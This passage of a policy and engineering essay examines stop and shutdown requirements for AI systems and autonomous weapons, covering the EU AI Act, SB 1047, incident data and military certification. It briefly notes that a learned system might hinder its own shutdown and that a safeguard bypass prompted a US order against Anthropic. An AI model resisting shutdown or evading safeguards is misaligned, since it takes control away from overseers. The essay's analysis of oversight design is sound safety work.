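Most other systems already on the market when the duties begin can stay as they are until their design changes significantly. The exemption covers the type and model rather than the individual unit. A company that lawfully sells one unit in November 2027 can keep selling identical units for years without meeting Article 14. That gives developers a reason to release a product early and to avoid design changes afterwards, including some that would make it safer.

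The Omnibus also put into law the separate route for machinery that lawmakers had agreed in May, so manufacturers will face the equivalent of Article 14 through the Machinery Regulation. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*, a French commentary, expects that manufacturers will in principle no longer need a separate conformity assessment under the AI Act. Until then, the gap in protection is small for robot arms, because machinery law and its standards already cover emergency stops in much more detail than Article 14 does. The gap is larger for built-in software that makes decisions about people, because cutting power to the machine's motors may not interrupt it.

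Perez points out that the AI Act leaves it to the deployer and the overseer to stop a running system, while public authorities can only take a system or model off the market. The Commission's AI Office, which supervises systems whose developer also made the underlying general-purpose model, can also fine a company and add daily penalties of up to 5% of its average daily turnover until it complies. For a company with a turnover of €3.65 billion a year, that is up to €500,000 a day. If the deployer refused to suspend a system that was harming people, it could keep running throughout a dispute with the authorities.

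### California's "full shutdown"

The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (SB 1047), which nearly became law, would have barred developers from training the largest AI models until they could "promptly enact a full shutdown." According to the law firm Pillsbury, the bill covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations at a cost above $100 million, and some models that other developers made by fine-tuning them.

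A full shutdown meant halting the training of the model and the operation of all covered models and derivatives under the developer's control. This definition is clearer than Article 14 about what stops, but narrower than the word "full" suggests. If 500 companies were running downloaded copies of a model on their own computers, the developer could have carried out a full shutdown and left all 500 copies working.

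An earlier version of the bill had a second way to stop training. According to the California State Assembly's analysis, that version would have required operators of large computer clusters to be able to shut down the resources a customer was using to train an advanced model. This resembles the relay that cuts a robot's power from outside its controller, because the cluster operator can end the training without the developer's software or cooperation.

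The developer would also have had to write down the conditions for a full shutdown in a safety protocol. According to Inside Global Tech, a law-firm blog, the protocol also had to contain compliance requirements that third parties could verify. Such a protocol would have been useful in an emergency, when a company has strong commercial reasons to delay a shutdown. But the developer would have chosen the conditions itself and could have made them so strict that they were never met.

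| | AI Act, Article 14 | SB 1047 |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | An overseer's decision | Conditions in the developer's own protocol |
| What stops | One high-risk system | Training, and all covered models the developer controls |
| Speed | Not specified | "Promptly" |
| End state | "Safe state", undefined | No longer operating |
| Permitted failure rate | Not specified | Not specified |
| Proof | Technical documents and a conformity assessment | A written protocol that third parties can check against |
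| Sanction | Fines | Enforcement by the Attorney General |

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. California's later law on frontier models, SB 53 of 2025, and New York's RAISE Act both regulate large developers, but neither includes the vetoed bill's shutdown duty, even in a weaker form. Perez finds no binding stop requirement in either law and writes that American state AI laws generally impose duties to report, assess or disclose.

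### Stop duties elsewhere

Perez surveyed forty AI laws, treaties, standards and company frameworks from several regions and found binding stop requirements in only seven. Three of these can apply to a system while it is running: the EU's AI Act, Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence of 2025 and Korea's Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization.

The Korean Act provides for an "emergency shutdown" of intelligent information services. A minister may recommend that a service adopt one, and anyone who receives a request to activate it must comply unless they have good cause not to. A company that ignores the recommendation may therefore have nothing to activate when a request arrives. The factory rules, by contrast, require the maker to fit the stop button before anyone needs it.

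The other four are Korea's newer AI law, two sets of Chinese measures and California's AI Transparency Act. They provide for stopping a service or ending someone's permission to use a system, but not necessarily for stopping the system itself. This is often enough for a chatbot, because a model that nobody can reach does little harm. It would be much less effective for software already controlling equipment, just as cancelling a drone operator's licence doesn't bring down the drone.

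No US federal law provides for stopping AI systems, although members of Congress introduced an "AI Kill Switch Act" in July 2026. The government has nevertheless caused a shutdown through export controls. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic, an AI developer, to bar all foreign nationals from its two most capable models. Perez cites an Axios report that the company had 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone.

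The order covered only some users, but Anthropic's only switch covered all of them, which factory engineers would recognise as a problem with the span of control. The restart was more orderly. Anthropic trained a filter against the method of bypassing its safeguards that had prompted the order, and access returned in stages until 1 July. No statute set the evidence needed for the stop or the conditions for ending it. Perez found that none of the forty instruments fully specifies when a system may resume.

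### Missing authority and missing mechanisms

Perez argues that talk of kill switches hides the harder part, deciding who may order a stop and on what evidence. He tested this on 1,213 incidents from a public database in which AI was central to the harm. Two language models from rival companies classified each incident independently, and he resolved their disagreements under rules he had fixed beforehand. In 972 incidents, or 80%, nothing stopped the system while the harm was happening. Of the 241 stops, only 32 came from a technical cutoff inside the system, and the rest came from companies, agencies, courts and service providers.

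For 632 of the incidents without a stop, Perez judged that one would have been possible but that something was missing. In 506 of them it was legal or institutional authority, and in 126 it was technology. This supports his argument for AI as a whole, but the pattern reverses in the cases most like weapons:

| Type of incident | Authority missing | Technology missing |
|---|---|---|
| Economic harm | 128 | 11 |
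| Physical harm | 13 | 51 |
| Systems acting over several steps with little supervision | 5 | 30 |

The reversal makes sense because a court can end the harm from a biased scoring program by ordering the company to withdraw it, but a court order can't stop a car that is about to hit someone. Armies also have less need than most organisations to create the authority to order a stop, since a commander can already order a unit to cease fire. The commander may still lack a mechanism that carries out the order in time.

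The counts are rough because the two models' judgments of whether a stop had been feasible matched in only about 60% of cases, and 18 of the 51 physical cases with missing technology involved chatbots, which harmed people through advice or encouragement rather than movement. The database also records only reported harms, so it seldom includes systems that a technician switched off in time, and 80% is probably too high for AI in general. A learned system might also hinder its own shutdown, though Perez classed only two incidents as resistance.

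### Whether standards can supply the details

Defenders of short stop provisions can reply that details belong in standards. A law changes slowly and has to cover thousands of products, while a technical committee can choose figures for one kind of machine and revise them as equipment improves. European machinery law already works this way. The formula for placing a light curtain, for example, comes from ISO, and this does not make workers less safe.

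The reply depends on the standards existing. Those for the AI Act are late, and the Omnibus cites the delay as one reason for postponing the high-risk duties. Lawmakers passed the safe-state provision before anyone had agreed how to test for a safe state. They have now required the Commission to request the missing standards "without undue delay".

Existing general AI standards don't fill the gap. ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 standard for managing AI within an organisation, suggests a plan for rolling back a faulty version and support for turning features off, but Perez notes that this is only guidance. The OECD's AI principles call for mechanisms, "as appropriate", to override, repair or safely decommission a system. A company could follow both without knowing how long its system takes to stop.

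A general standard cannot set one stopping time for every AI system, but it could prescribe how to set a time for each. ISO 13849-1 already takes this approach to reliability. Designers of presses and packaging lines can use its risk graph to find their limit on failures. A standard for Article 14 could require the provider to list everything the system controls, choose an end state for each item, measure the slowest stop and justify a failure rate. The waterworks would then need a fallback controller, while the face-recognition system might need only a switch.

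Makers of regulated products would have a strong incentive to follow such a standard. Some product laws let a manufacturer avoid an outside examination by applying harmonised standards. For high-risk AI, the Omnibus now allows this only if those standards, or equivalent Commission specifications, cover all the Act's high-risk requirements, including Article 14. A manufacturer without a standard for its stop function would therefore need an outside examination.

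None of this provides figures for weapons. Committees working on Article 14 have no reason to consider jammed radio links or live warheads, because the Act doesn't apply to them. A defence ministry could copy the Act's wording on halting in a safe state into a contract, but it would also have to write the supporting standard.

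## Choosing a safe state for a weapon: the argument since 2018

Anyone who writes a stopping standard for weapons has to decide what a weapon should do once it has stopped attacking. In June 2018, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) invited robotics and AI specialists to Geneva to discuss how people keep control of civilian machines. Its 2019 report, *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics*, compares autonomous weapons with factory robots, autopilots and self-driving cars. The ICRC concluded that people must at least be able to deactivate a weapon, but it did not work out which end state would suit a particular weapon.

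### What the ICRC took from civilian standards

According to the ICRC, a person supervising an autonomous machine can intervene only if she understands what the machine is doing and what is around it, has enough time to act, and has a means of acting, such as a radio link or a physical switch. An operator whose screen has frozen may have a working stop switch and plenty of time to press it, but she can't tell whether she needs to.

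Even an operator who meets all three conditions may not intervene. People tend to trust automated systems too much, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. The ICRC also warns of a "moral buffer", in which an operator treats the machine as an authority and shifts responsibility for its actions onto it.

The ICRC then looked at what civilian standards require. The last column below suggests what each requirement could mean for a weapon.

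| Machine | Requirements the ICRC cites | Possible counterpart in a weapon |
|---|---|---|
| Factory robot | A manual stop overrides all other controls, cuts power to moving parts and lasts until someone resets it; losing power must not release a dangerous load | A stop that overrides the targeting software; losing power must not fire or drop anything |
| Autopilot | Each pilot has a quick way to disengage it; overriding it must not create a danger | Each operator has a stop; taking over during an attack must leave the weapon controllable |
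| Self-driving car | It alerts the operator to a malfunction, a remote controller can know its status at all times, and it can fall back to a minimal risk condition | The weapon reports faults and whether it is armed, and has an end state chosen in advance |

The ICRC believes standards for human control of weapons should be "at least as stringent" as the civilian ones. This is reasonable, but civilian standards are strict about different things. The robot standard requires cutting the power, which would make an armed drone crash, while the aviation standard requires leaving the crew with an aircraft they can fly.

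The ICRC recognised that an immediate stop can be more dangerous than waiting, for example on a busy highway. Handing control back to a person can also be dangerous. Scharre's *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016), a study for the Washington think tank CNAS, describes the loss of Air France Flight 447 in 2009. The airspeed indicators froze, the autopilot disengaged and the pilots took over an aircraft that was flying normally. They misunderstood its behaviour and stalled it, and it crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board.

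The ICRC calls supervision, intervention and the ability to deactivate "absolute minimum requirements", but says even a design that allows timely intervention is "no panacea". It suggests building weapons that always alert the operator early enough for her to intervene before they attack.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Scharre measures the danger of an autonomous weapon by how much damage it could do before someone stops it. This depends on how powerful its munitions are, how fast it attacks, how much ammunition it carries, how far it can reach and how long it runs before it is stopped. An army also has to consider every identical weapon in use at the same time, since they probably share any software flaw.

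The same measure would work for a robot arm. But everyone who runs a nuclear plant or a spacecraft wants it to operate safely, while a weapon has an enemy who looks for ways to make it fail. Scharre also compares weapons with stock exchanges, where regulators introduced automatic trading halts after the "flash crash" of 2010. No regulator can impose a similar halt on two opposing armies, so each has to build its own safeguards.

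Blanchard, Novelli and colleagues, in *A Risk-Based Regulatory Approach to Autonomous Weapon Systems*, object to borrowing civilian frameworks for judging risk, because combatants and civilians have different rights in armed conflict and the acceptable level of risk differs between them. A factory's rules protect everyone near the robot equally, but an army may lawfully aim a gun at enemy soldiers. This is a good reason not to copy the risk graph that factory designers use to set a performance level, but a weaker reason not to copy the safety mechanisms. Blanchard and colleagues themselves list fail-safes, geographical limits, remote deactivation and limits on operating time among the ways to reduce risk.

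Amoroso and Tamburrini also think a single rule for every weapon would be a mistake. Their report for a group of academics who campaign for robot arms control, *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems “Meaningful”?*, proposes that a person choose each target by default. For weapons that defend sites or vehicles with people in them, they accept that supervision by a person who can veto an attack might be enough. They consider loitering a strong reason for stricter control because it makes a weapon's behaviour harder to predict.

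Their distinction also helps in choosing safe states. The ICRC's *Autonomous weapon systems* (2014) reported that existing autonomous weapons mostly stood in fixed positions and fired at military objects in places with few people. A gun defending a base resembles these weapons much more than a loitering munition does.

### A gun that defends a base

Suppose an army protects a base with a radar-guided gun that shoots down rockets and mortar shells. The gun fires automatically, while an operator in a bunker watches and can stop it over a cable. Such guns exist. Defense Industry Daily's *Phalanx CIWS* describes a naval gun, later adapted for use on land, that can fire autonomously or under manual command.

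According to the US Department of Defense's *Phalanx Close-In Weapons System*, later models of the naval gun fire 4,500 rounds a minute and hold 1,550 rounds. At that rate, 75 rounds a second, the magazine would be empty in about 21 seconds. If we assume that the operator takes 1.5 seconds to notice that the gun is firing at the wrong thing and 0.5 seconds to press the button, and that the equipment takes 0.25 seconds to react, the gun would fire about 169 rounds in those 2.25 seconds. If we assume that an automatic stop takes 0.1 seconds, it would fire about 8.

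Neither stop affects a round that has left the barrel. If a round takes two seconds to reach its target, up to 150 rounds may be in the air when firing stops.

An automatic stop needs something simple to detect, such as the direction of the barrel. The army could forbid the gun to fire towards a nearby town. If the barrel turns at 60° a second and the automatic stop takes 0.1 seconds, the stop has to trigger at least 6° before the edge of the forbidden arc. An operator who takes 2.25 seconds would have to start 135° before the edge. The barrel may still swing across the town, as long as the gun can no longer fire when it gets there.

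Forbidden arcs can also move. Scharre describes C-RAM, an American system that protects bases from rockets and mortars. It creates a "Do Not Engage Sector" around each friendly aircraft, and a person must still press a button to approve each target. Approval need not delay the first shot. Suppose the radar detects a shell 3 km away, the gun can hit it at 1 km and the shell travels at 200 m/s. The operator then has ten seconds to decide before the shell comes into range. But if ten shells arrive together, she has one second for each. By Scharre's count, at least 30 countries have defensive weapons with a mode that doesn't wait for approval, because they fear such mass attacks.

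The gun needs a different stop for each main part. The firing circuit suits a category 0 stop, which cuts its power at once. The motors that aim the barrel suit a category 1 stop, in which they turn the barrel towards a safe sector, such as an earth bank, before losing power. The radar should keep working so it can warn people to take shelter. A single master switch would stop the firing, but it would also leave the barrel pointing wherever it was last aimed and silence the alarm.

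| Fault | End state for the gun |
|---|---|
| A sensor fails, or two sensors disagree | Hold fire with power on; cut firing power if the fault lasts |
| The link to the operator fails | Hold fire with power on; soldiers beside the gun can take over |
| The operator presses stop | Cut firing power, then point the barrel to the safe sector |
| The barrel nears the edge of its permitted arc | Cut firing power and turn the barrel back |

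Holding fire with power on is a category 2 stop, and it has the same weakness as a robot's monitored standstill. The firing circuit is still live, so a software fault could set the gun off. If a separate monitor needed 0.1 seconds to detect the fault and cut the power, the gun would fire about 8 rounds. That risk may be acceptable during a short pause with the barrel pointing at empty sky, but not while a mechanic is standing in front of it. An operator's stop should cut the firing power, as a factory emergency stop does.

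### A munition that searches for its target

Suppose the army also has a 10 kg loitering munition that searches a 20 km by 20 km square for enemy radars. It circles 300 m above the ground at 30 m/s for up to two hours and dives on its target at 60 m/s. An operator can send it a stop command by radio. These figures are assumptions.

The ICRC uses anti-radar munitions to explain why reliability is not enough. Even if such a weapon never malfunctions and attacks only the right type of radar, the person who launches it doesn't know which radar it will hit, when, or whether civilians are nearby. The operator may therefore not know that a stop is needed, and might be unable to order one anyway. Scharre notes that it may be impossible to recall the Harpy, an anti-radar munition that can stay in the air for over two and a half hours.

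A designer can make stopping much easier by leaving the fuze unarmed during the search and arming it only in the dive. If the munition develops a fault while circling, it only has to stay unarmed, which is simpler than making a live warhead safe again. Most of the remaining danger is in the last few seconds.

Suppose a bus pulls up beside the radar during the dive, and the operator wants the munition to land at least 50 m away. If the munition can accelerate sideways at 20 m/s², moving 50 m takes √(2 × 50 / 20) ≈ 2.2 seconds. Adding the gun operator's 2.25 seconds gives about 4.5 seconds, in which the munition travels 270 m. The order therefore comes too late if the munition is less than 270 m away when the bus arrives.

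Even this estimate may be too optimistic about how quickly a person can recognise a mistake. Scharre recounts an American attack on a suspected radar in Serbia in April 1999. An officer in an aircraft was steering a missile using its infrared camera, whose picture became clearer 12 seconds before impact. With 3 seconds left, after seeing what looked like a church steeple, he said he was ditching the missile and steered it into an empty field several hundred metres away. If the loitering munition's operator also needed nine seconds to be sure, the bus would have to appear when the munition was still about 670 m from its target.

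| Fault | End state for the munition |
|---|---|
| The target sensor fails | Stay unarmed and ditch in a chosen area |
| The link to the operator fails | Break off, circle for a minute in case the link returns, then ditch unarmed |
| The operator sends a stop | Break off and disarm, then ditch |
| It nears the edge of its permitted area | Disarm and turn back; if it doesn't turn, come down before the edge |

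The last end state needs more space than it seems to. If the munition glides 8 m forward for every metre it drops, it can travel 2.4 km after its motor stops, so the army would have to keep people out of a strip that wide. If the control surfaces instead make it drop, as on some unmanned aircraft on test ranges, it comes down within about 235 m, ignoring air resistance.

The factory categories are of little use for the aircraft itself, but they apply to the warhead's firing circuit, which should lose power at once. For the flight, the designer needs a hierarchy like the one for driverless cars:

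| What still works | Where the munition ends up |
|---|---|
| Everything | In a recovery area or the best ditching area, unarmed |
| Motor, steering and position sensing | In the nearest ditching area, unarmed |
| Steering and position sensing, but no motor | On the emptiest ground within gliding range, unarmed |
| Only the circuit that disarms the warhead | Wherever it falls, unarmed |

For the third row, a gliding range of 2.4 km means that one ditching area serves about 18 km² of the search area. The square covers 400 km², so the army would need to find more than 22 ditching areas to be sure that one was always within reach. Flying higher would reduce the number.

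Self-destruction is missing from the hierarchy because it conflicts with disarming. If both use the same detonator, a munition can't blow itself up after disarming, so keeping self-destruction available means leaving it armed. An army may prefer self-destruction because it keeps the munition out of enemy hands and leaves less explosive behind. But a faulty position sensor could make the munition explode over a village. Disarming is the better choice where there may be people below. Self-destruction is more suitable over open sea, or as a last resort when the circuit indicates that it has failed to disarm the warhead.

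### When stopping exposes the defenders

If an army stops its gun, the people the gun protects may be killed, so soldiers might reasonably prefer a weapon that is hard to stop.

The size of this risk depends on why the gun stops. Suppose it stops needlessly for one minute a day, and one rocket a week arrives at a random time. The chance that a given rocket arrives during the stop is 1 in 1,440, or about once in 28 years. But stops and attacks may not be independent. If one rocket attack in ten cuts the cable or disrupts the radar, the gun would be out of action for about five attacks a year. The designer should therefore focus on preventing the faults that an attack itself causes, for example by burying a second cable along another route.

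An army may sometimes accept exposure to attack, as the American use of the Patriot air-defence missile system shows. During the invasion of Iraq in March 2003, a Patriot battery mistook a British Tornado aircraft for an anti-radar missile and shot it down, killing its crew. According to Scharre, the Americans then kept the Patriots on standby to prevent automatic firing. Leaving the system active was dangerous too, since two of its 11 engagements during the invasion hit friendly aircraft.

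The second shooting happened because the standby had no proper restart rule. On 2 April a battery falsely reported an incoming missile, and the operator changed the system from standby to ready. The operator had forgotten or didn't know that the system was still in automatic firing mode. It launched a missile that brought down an American F/A-18 and killed its pilot. Under the factory rule that resetting a stop must not start anything, the system would have needed a separate command to fire after the change to ready.

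One reply to the exposed-defender objection is to offer several grades of stop. The operator of the base gun could have commands to reject one target, block one arc, hold all fire, or cut the firing power. If the operator rejected a track that turned out to be a helicopter, the gun could still shoot at rockets elsewhere. The drawback is that more grades make the controls more complex, and the Patriot's modes show how this can confuse operators. Under stress an operator may choose the wrong grade, so one large button should always give the strongest stop.

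A weapon that holds fire can still look dangerous to others. A day after the Tornado was lost, an American F-16 pilot destroyed a Patriot radar that had locked on to his aircraft. The safe state should therefore stop the firing and end any radar lock on a friendly aircraft, but leave the search radar on to give warnings.

The other reply is that a weapon can be stopped separately from its platform. Suppose an armed robotic vehicle escorts a convoy and its gun starts tracking a civilian car. If the gun has its own stop circuit, the operator can deactivate it while the vehicle drives on, releases smoke or blocks the road. The soldiers behind it lose some firepower but keep some protection. A separate circuit also helps the buyer, because an examiner can test whether it stops the gun firing without proving that the vehicle's navigation software is safe.

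Separating the gun's controls from the vehicle's is of little use unless the wiring is separate too. If the gun and the steering share a computer and it crashes, the vehicle can be disabled while faulty software still controls the gun. Separate circuits add cost and weight. A loitering munition can't fully separate the two, because the aircraft is part of the weapon. Even if it doesn't explode, a 10 kg munition flying at 60 m/s has about as much kinetic energy as a 1,500 kg car at 18 km/h.

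Scharre distinguishes three designs for vehicles that lose contact with their operators. A "fail-safe" vehicle attacks only targets that a person has already approved and defends itself without lethal force, for example by jamming. A "fail-dangerous" vehicle may also use limited lethal force in self-defence, and a "fail-deadly" one may attack new targets on its own. His "fail-safe" is a much weaker standard than the one used in factories, because the vehicle can still carry out an approved attack after losing contact. If the target has left and a family has moved in, nobody can call off the attack. A contract that requires a "fail-safe" vehicle should therefore specify whether earlier approvals remain valid after contact is lost.

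### Jammed and forged commands

If a weapon's stop works by radio, the enemy can jam the link so that a genuine stop command doesn't arrive, or forge a command to disarm the weapon.

Authentication makes messages difficult to forge. As on a radio-controlled crane, a running number guards against replayed messages, and the console uses a secret key to add a code that the weapon checks. An enemy making 1,000 guesses a second could try every 16-bit code in about a minute but would need almost 600 million years to try every 64-bit code.

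Longer messages are slightly more likely to arrive damaged. If interference corrupts one bit in 1,000, a 200-bit message gets through intact 82% of the time, and adding 64 bits lowers this to 77%. If the console sends the longer command three times and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one copy arrives intact rises to nearly 99%.

Managing the keys is harder, because an operator who takes over with an outdated key can't stop her own weapon, and an enemy who captures a working console can stop it. If each weapon has its own key that expires after the mission, a captured console does less damage, but soldiers have more chances to load the wrong key.

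Authentication does not protect against jamming, because the weapon never receives the message. The usual solution is a timed permission to fire, which the operator has to keep renewing. If jamming blocks the renewal, the permission expires and the weapon stops attacking.

The length of the permission is a trade-off between safety and availability. Suppose the link to the loitering munition is clear for ten minutes and jammed for the next ten, over and over:

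| Permission lasts | Share of time it may attack | Longest wait for a jammed stop | Distance flown in that time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 51% | 10 seconds | 300 m |
| 1 minute | 55% | 1 minute | 1.8 km |
| 5 minutes | 75% | 5 minutes | 9 km |
| 10 minutes | 100% | 10 minutes | 18 km |

If the enemy jams continuously, the munition becomes harmless as soon as its current permission expires. A timed permission lets a jammer achieve nearly everything a forged stop command would, without needing a key. An army that finds this unacceptable could use ten-minute permissions over open sea and ten-second ones near a town, or put the operator closer. Scharre argues that capable armies will still have some jam-resistant communications of limited range and bandwidth, which could let a person in a nearby vehicle approve each attack. The base gun avoids most of the problem because it has a cable,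 so its permission can last half a second.

Removing the radio link altogether, which some might prefer as a defense against hacking, is a strange choice according to Scharre. Malware can still get in during maintenance, for example on a USB stick, and without a link the army can't retake control when the weapon goes wrong.

Permissions need stronger protection than stop commands. An enemy who forges a stop takes one weapon out of the battle, but one who forges a permission could keep a faulty weapon attacking after its own side has tried to stop it.

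### Who can reach the button

An army can't put a factory-style stop button on the outside of a weapon that enemy soldiers may approach, but it can often put one inside its own perimeter. According to Scharre, today's supervised autonomous weapons are on staffed ships, bases and vehicles, where people can disable them by hand if the software fails. A remote operator can stop a weapon only through software, and a hack that made it attack might also block her command.

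The base gun could therefore have a few emergency-stop buttons around it, each wired directly to the firing circuit. Anyone on the base could press one, but only the operator could allow the gun to fire again. If 500 people live there and one person in 100 presses a button wrongly each year, the gun would stop needlessly five times a year. If each stop lasts a minute, the gun would lose five minutes a year, which seems a small drawback. A saboteur could press a button too, but anyone that close to the gun could also damage it.

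Nobody can give people under a loitering munition the same protection. They may be in enemy territory, and a button that worked for them would also work for enemy soldiers. The army has to protect them by setting limits before launch. The ICRC recommends limiting a weapon's task, area and operating time because this makes its effects more predictable. These limits need no radio link. Cutting the search from two hours to ten minutes would reduce the distance flown from 216 km to 18 km, and a map could mark hospitals and camps as places where the fuze must stay unarmed.

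### Ditching over unknown ground

The ditching areas are also safe only if the army's information about them is correct. A field that was empty on yesterday's satellite picture may have refugees in it today. A robot's designer decides where the fence goes and who may enter, but the army doesn't control the ground or the people on it.

Rough numbers can still show which precautions matter most. Assume that a live warhead endangers everyone within 25 m, an area of about 2,000 m², and that an unarmed munition endangers only people within about 10 m². With people spread evenly outdoors, the average number in danger when it comes down is:

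| | Farmland, 10 people per km² | Town, 3,000 people per km² |
|---|---|---|
| Live warhead | 0.02 | 6 |
| Unarmed | 0.0001 | 0.03 |

Under these assumptions, an unarmed munition falling on a town endangers about as many people as a live one falling on farmland. The munition should therefore disarm before it spends its remaining battery on reaching a safer place. Flying to farmland is still worthwhile after that, because it reduces the remaining danger by a factor of 300. A munition with a camera can also check the ditching area for people and move on to another if it detects any, although the detector may miss someone lying in long grass.

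A designer could use the unknown terrain as an excuse for a poor end state. Suppose jamming blocks the munition's only satellite receiver and it comes down, unarmed, beside a school. That may have been the best condition it could reach, but an army should expect jamming, so an assessor could fairly count the lack of a second navigation system as a failure.

An unarmed munition on the ground still contains explosive, so the end state has to include a record of where it landed. The munition can transmit its position just before landing, or the operator can estimate the landing site from its last known position. Without that record, the people who clear the area later will have to search up to 400 km² for the munition.

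## Testing and certifying a weapon's stop function, 2012 to 2026

A gun that should cut its firing power at the edge of a forbidden arc is safe only if the cutoff works, and someone has to show that it does before soldiers rely on it. Armed forces already test and review weapons and formally accept the remaining risks. But their main rules seldom treat stopping as a separate function with its own failure limit, and the organisation that wants the weapon usually decides whether it passes.

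### Directive 3000.09

The Pentagon issued the first edition of Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapons, in November 2012. The policy was meant to make failures that lead to unintended attacks less likely and less harmful. Its list of causes of such failures, as quoted by the Federation of American Scientists, includes human error, malfunctions, coding errors, degraded communications and enemy cyberattacks.

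The Department of Defense published the second edition of *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* in 2023. Breaking Defense reported that it grew from 15 pages to 24, mainly by adding ethical principles, a flowchart of go/no-go decisions and a working group, and that it set no major new limits on developing autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch (2023) called the directive an inadequate response to the risks.

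The closest it comes to a stopping rule is a requirement that a weapon complete an engagement within the period and area that the commander and operator intended. If the weapon can't, it must end the engagement or get further input from the operator before continuing. If jamming cuts off the operator, the only option is to end the engagement. The 2012 edition had only the time limit.

The directive sets no maximum time or area, and it doesn't specify what should happen to the warhead after the weapon stops. A loitering munition that ended its search by crashing with a live fuze would arguably comply. The directive also requires realistic tests against an enemy who adapts, and controls with clear procedures for activating and deactivating the system's functions. These requirements give testers a reason to try the stop function, but the directive doesn't specify how many times to try it or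 how many failures to allow.

Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons twice, before formal development and before fielding, though the Deputy Secretary can waive the review when the military need is urgent. The anti-radar munition in the previous section would need both approvals. The base gun would not, because the directive exempts supervised weapons that defend staffed sites against sudden or massed attacks. The exemption is understandable for a gun with soldiers beside it, but the Patriot batteries that shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003 were also supervised defensive weapons.

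The White House memorandum of 5 June 2026 gave the Pentagon until 3 September to update the directive. No new edition had appeared by the end of that month, according to RTVI's *«Смерть от тысячи порезов»*, a Russian summary of a Washington Post report. The memorandum also ordered a review every year after the update, which is the directive's first fixed revision cycle, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*.

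CSIS wants the update to widen the definition of an autonomous weapon to cover the software connecting sensors to weapons. If a commander halts the targeting software, targets it has already sent may still be in the guns' queues, so a stop test under that definition would have to check whether the halt withdraws them.

### Who signs for the remaining risk

Directive 3000.09 refers designers to MIL-STD-882E, the Pentagon's 2012 standard for system safety, which received minor changes in 2023. Under the standard, engineers list a system's hazards and grade each one by the severity and likelihood of the accident it could cause. The highest severity grade, "catastrophic", covers any accident that could kill someone, whether it would kill one person or fifty. The risk graph for factory machines also does not distinguish accidents by the number of deaths.

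An appendix gives example probabilities. A "remote" accident has a probability between one in a million and one in 1,000 over the life of an item, and an "improbable" one has a probability below one in a million. A catastrophic accident counts as a serious risk if it is remote and as a medium risk if it is improbable.

Suppose one flight in 50 of a loitering munition would kill a bystander unless the operator stopped it, and the stop fails once in 1,000 attempts. The chance of a death is then one in 50,000 per flight, which the standard grades as "remote". The maker would have to bring the stop's failure rate below one in 20,000 for the accident to be graded "improbable". But the accident would still be graded "remote" if the stop failed once in 25 attempts (1/25 × 1/50 = 1/1,250). The standard would therefore give the same grade to a poor stop and to one several hundred times better.

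The grade determines who may accept the risk. A programme manager can accept a medium risk. A serious risk goes to the executive responsible for a group of programmes, and a high risk goes to the service's top acquisition official. Representatives of the future users must also agree to serious and high risks. Even a high risk can be accepted, so following the standard doesn't guarantee that the stop function works well.

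The standard also sorts software by how much control it has. The top category, "autonomous", is for software whose mistakes nothing can reliably detect and correct before an accident. Unlike in everyday usage, a gun's targeting software could count as autonomous even with a human supervisor, if the gun fires 169 rounds before she can react. A separate device that blocks fire towards the town would move the targeting software down one category.

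If a mistake could kill, software in either of the top two categories needs analysis of its requirements, architecture, design and code, as well as thorough safety tests. A team that doesn't complete this work must treat the risk as high. Reading a neural network's code reveals little about its behaviour, which depends on millions of learned numbers. A designer can move the software to a less demanding level by adding redundant, independent safeguards for each hazard, which gives the maker a practical reason to build a separate stop path.

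### Safety cases in Britain

Britain's Ministry of Defence published JSP 936, its directive on dependable AI, in November 2024. It applies the ministry's ethical principles for AI, including reliability, and makes named senior officers responsible for seeing that their organisations follow them. It is mainly about management and does not set a stopping time or a failure rate.

British defence contractors also work under Def Stan 00-056, a standard that calls for a safety case. For the base gun, the contractor would have to argue from evidence that the firing circuit loses power in time, including when the targeting computer has crashed.

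A safety case can still be worthless. In September 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. Its safety case had been completed the year before. In 2009 Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, found that it was full of errors and had missed the dangers it should have exposed. The people who prepared it had assumed that an aircraft with a long service record must be safe. Britain responded by setting up the Military Aviation Authority, a regulator inside the Ministry of Defence but separate from the people who buy and fly military aircraft.

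### Legal review of new weapons

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires member states to determine whether international law would prohibit using a new weapon in some or all circumstances. The United States has not joined the protocol but reviews its weapons under its own policy.

Article 36 doesn't mention stopping a weapon, so a legal reviewer can consider it only under other rules. For an unanchored contact mine, the reviewer can check whether it becomes harmless within the hour allowed by the 1907 convention. Most weapons have no such time limit, and the most relevant rule for them is Article 57, which requires attackers to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military objective or that the expected harm to civilians would be excessive.

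A duty to fit a stop is hard to derive from this. Armies lawfully fire artillery shells, which nobody can recall either. But a shell is in the air for perhaps a minute, while the loitering munition searches for two hours, during which a school bus can arrive. A lawyer could reasonably approve the munition for ten-minute searches but refuse it for two-hour ones unless the operator can call it off. That condition would be useful, but Article 36 doesn't require a state to publish it, use any particular test method or let an outsider check the result.

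In September 2026 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth shortened these reviews for weapons that shoot down drones. Under his memo, lawyers should finish within ten days of receiving the information they need, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. Lawyers can read a test report in ten days, but running the tests takes longer. The deadline will do little harm if lawyers count stop-test results as required information, so that the ten days begin only once they have the results. Hegseth later issued a corrected copy of the guidance (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*).

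### Civilian practices and their military counterparts

Most of the civilian practices have some military equivalent, though often for a related problem such as accidental arming. The last column contains a judgement of how well each civilian practice would work for a weapon's stop function.

| Civilian practice | Military counterpart | Would it work for a weapon's stop? |
|---|---|---|
| Numeric reliability target, such as a performance level | Limits for fuzes and for termination systems on test ranges; none for stopping in Directive 3000.09 | Yes, with a second limit on needless stops |
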